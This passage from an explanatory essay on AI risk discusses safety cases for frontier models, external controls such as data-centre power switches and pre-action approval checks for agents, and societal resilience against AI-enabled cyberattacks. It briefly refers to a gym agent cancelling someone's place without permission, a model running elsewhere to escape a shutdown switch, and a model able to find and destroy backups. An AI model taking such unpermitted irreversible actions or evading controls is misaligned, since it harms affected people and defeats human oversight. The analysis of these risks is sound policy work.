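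Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think the methods do transfer if developers use them throughout a model's life. They criticise existing safety cases for frontier models, in which developers tend to argue that a model is safe to release because they have found nothing wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. An AI developer could similarly change a model's training to limit how much it can help somebody make a biological weapon. Before building a model with a design that hides its reasoning, the developer could also consider the risks of that design.

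Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a theoretical example, so they have not shown that it would produce a convincing case for a real frontier model. Westover would probably agree with them that a lack of bad test results is not enough. They disagree about whether developers can now offer anything much better.

Engineering methods should transfer more easily to the equipment around a model. An engineer doesn't need to understand a model to specify and test a switch that cuts the power to its data centre, just as a guard can limit a dose of anaesthetic however badly the model performs. The switch doesn't help if the model is also running somewhere else, or if nobody realises it is needed.

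Lu and Bengio want controls of this kind around AI agents. Before an agent takes an important action, other software would estimate the consequences, check whether the agent has permission, and then allow the action, ask a person or block it. Approval would then come before each irreversible action, as well as before release. The gym agent could have looked up classes freely but would have needed permission to cancel somebody's place. The designers would have to recognise which actions people can't undo, and an agent might still do serious harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

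### Making failures survivable

People can also prepare so that a failure does less damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they also recommend reforming institutions. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the technology's abilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

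Resilience can change whether a failure meets the three conditions. A cyberattack could shut down a hospital for weeks if its only copies of patients' records are on the network. If the hospital keeps copies offline and its staff have practised working without computers, it can treat patients during the attack and restore the records afterwards. Constantin reports that, after AISI's test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

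These preparations work no matter who built the model behind the attack, whereas a country's approval rules may not reach a developer abroad. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Backups can limit the damage from a cyberattack without such an agreement. But they would help much less if people lost control of a model that could find and destroy them. The argument for requiring approval first is strongest for that danger.

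Resilience also takes time to build. Some hospital workstations still had the Conficker worm eight months after the patch against it came out. About eight months also passed between AISI's report of the first success on its weakly defended network and its report on Zero Energy.
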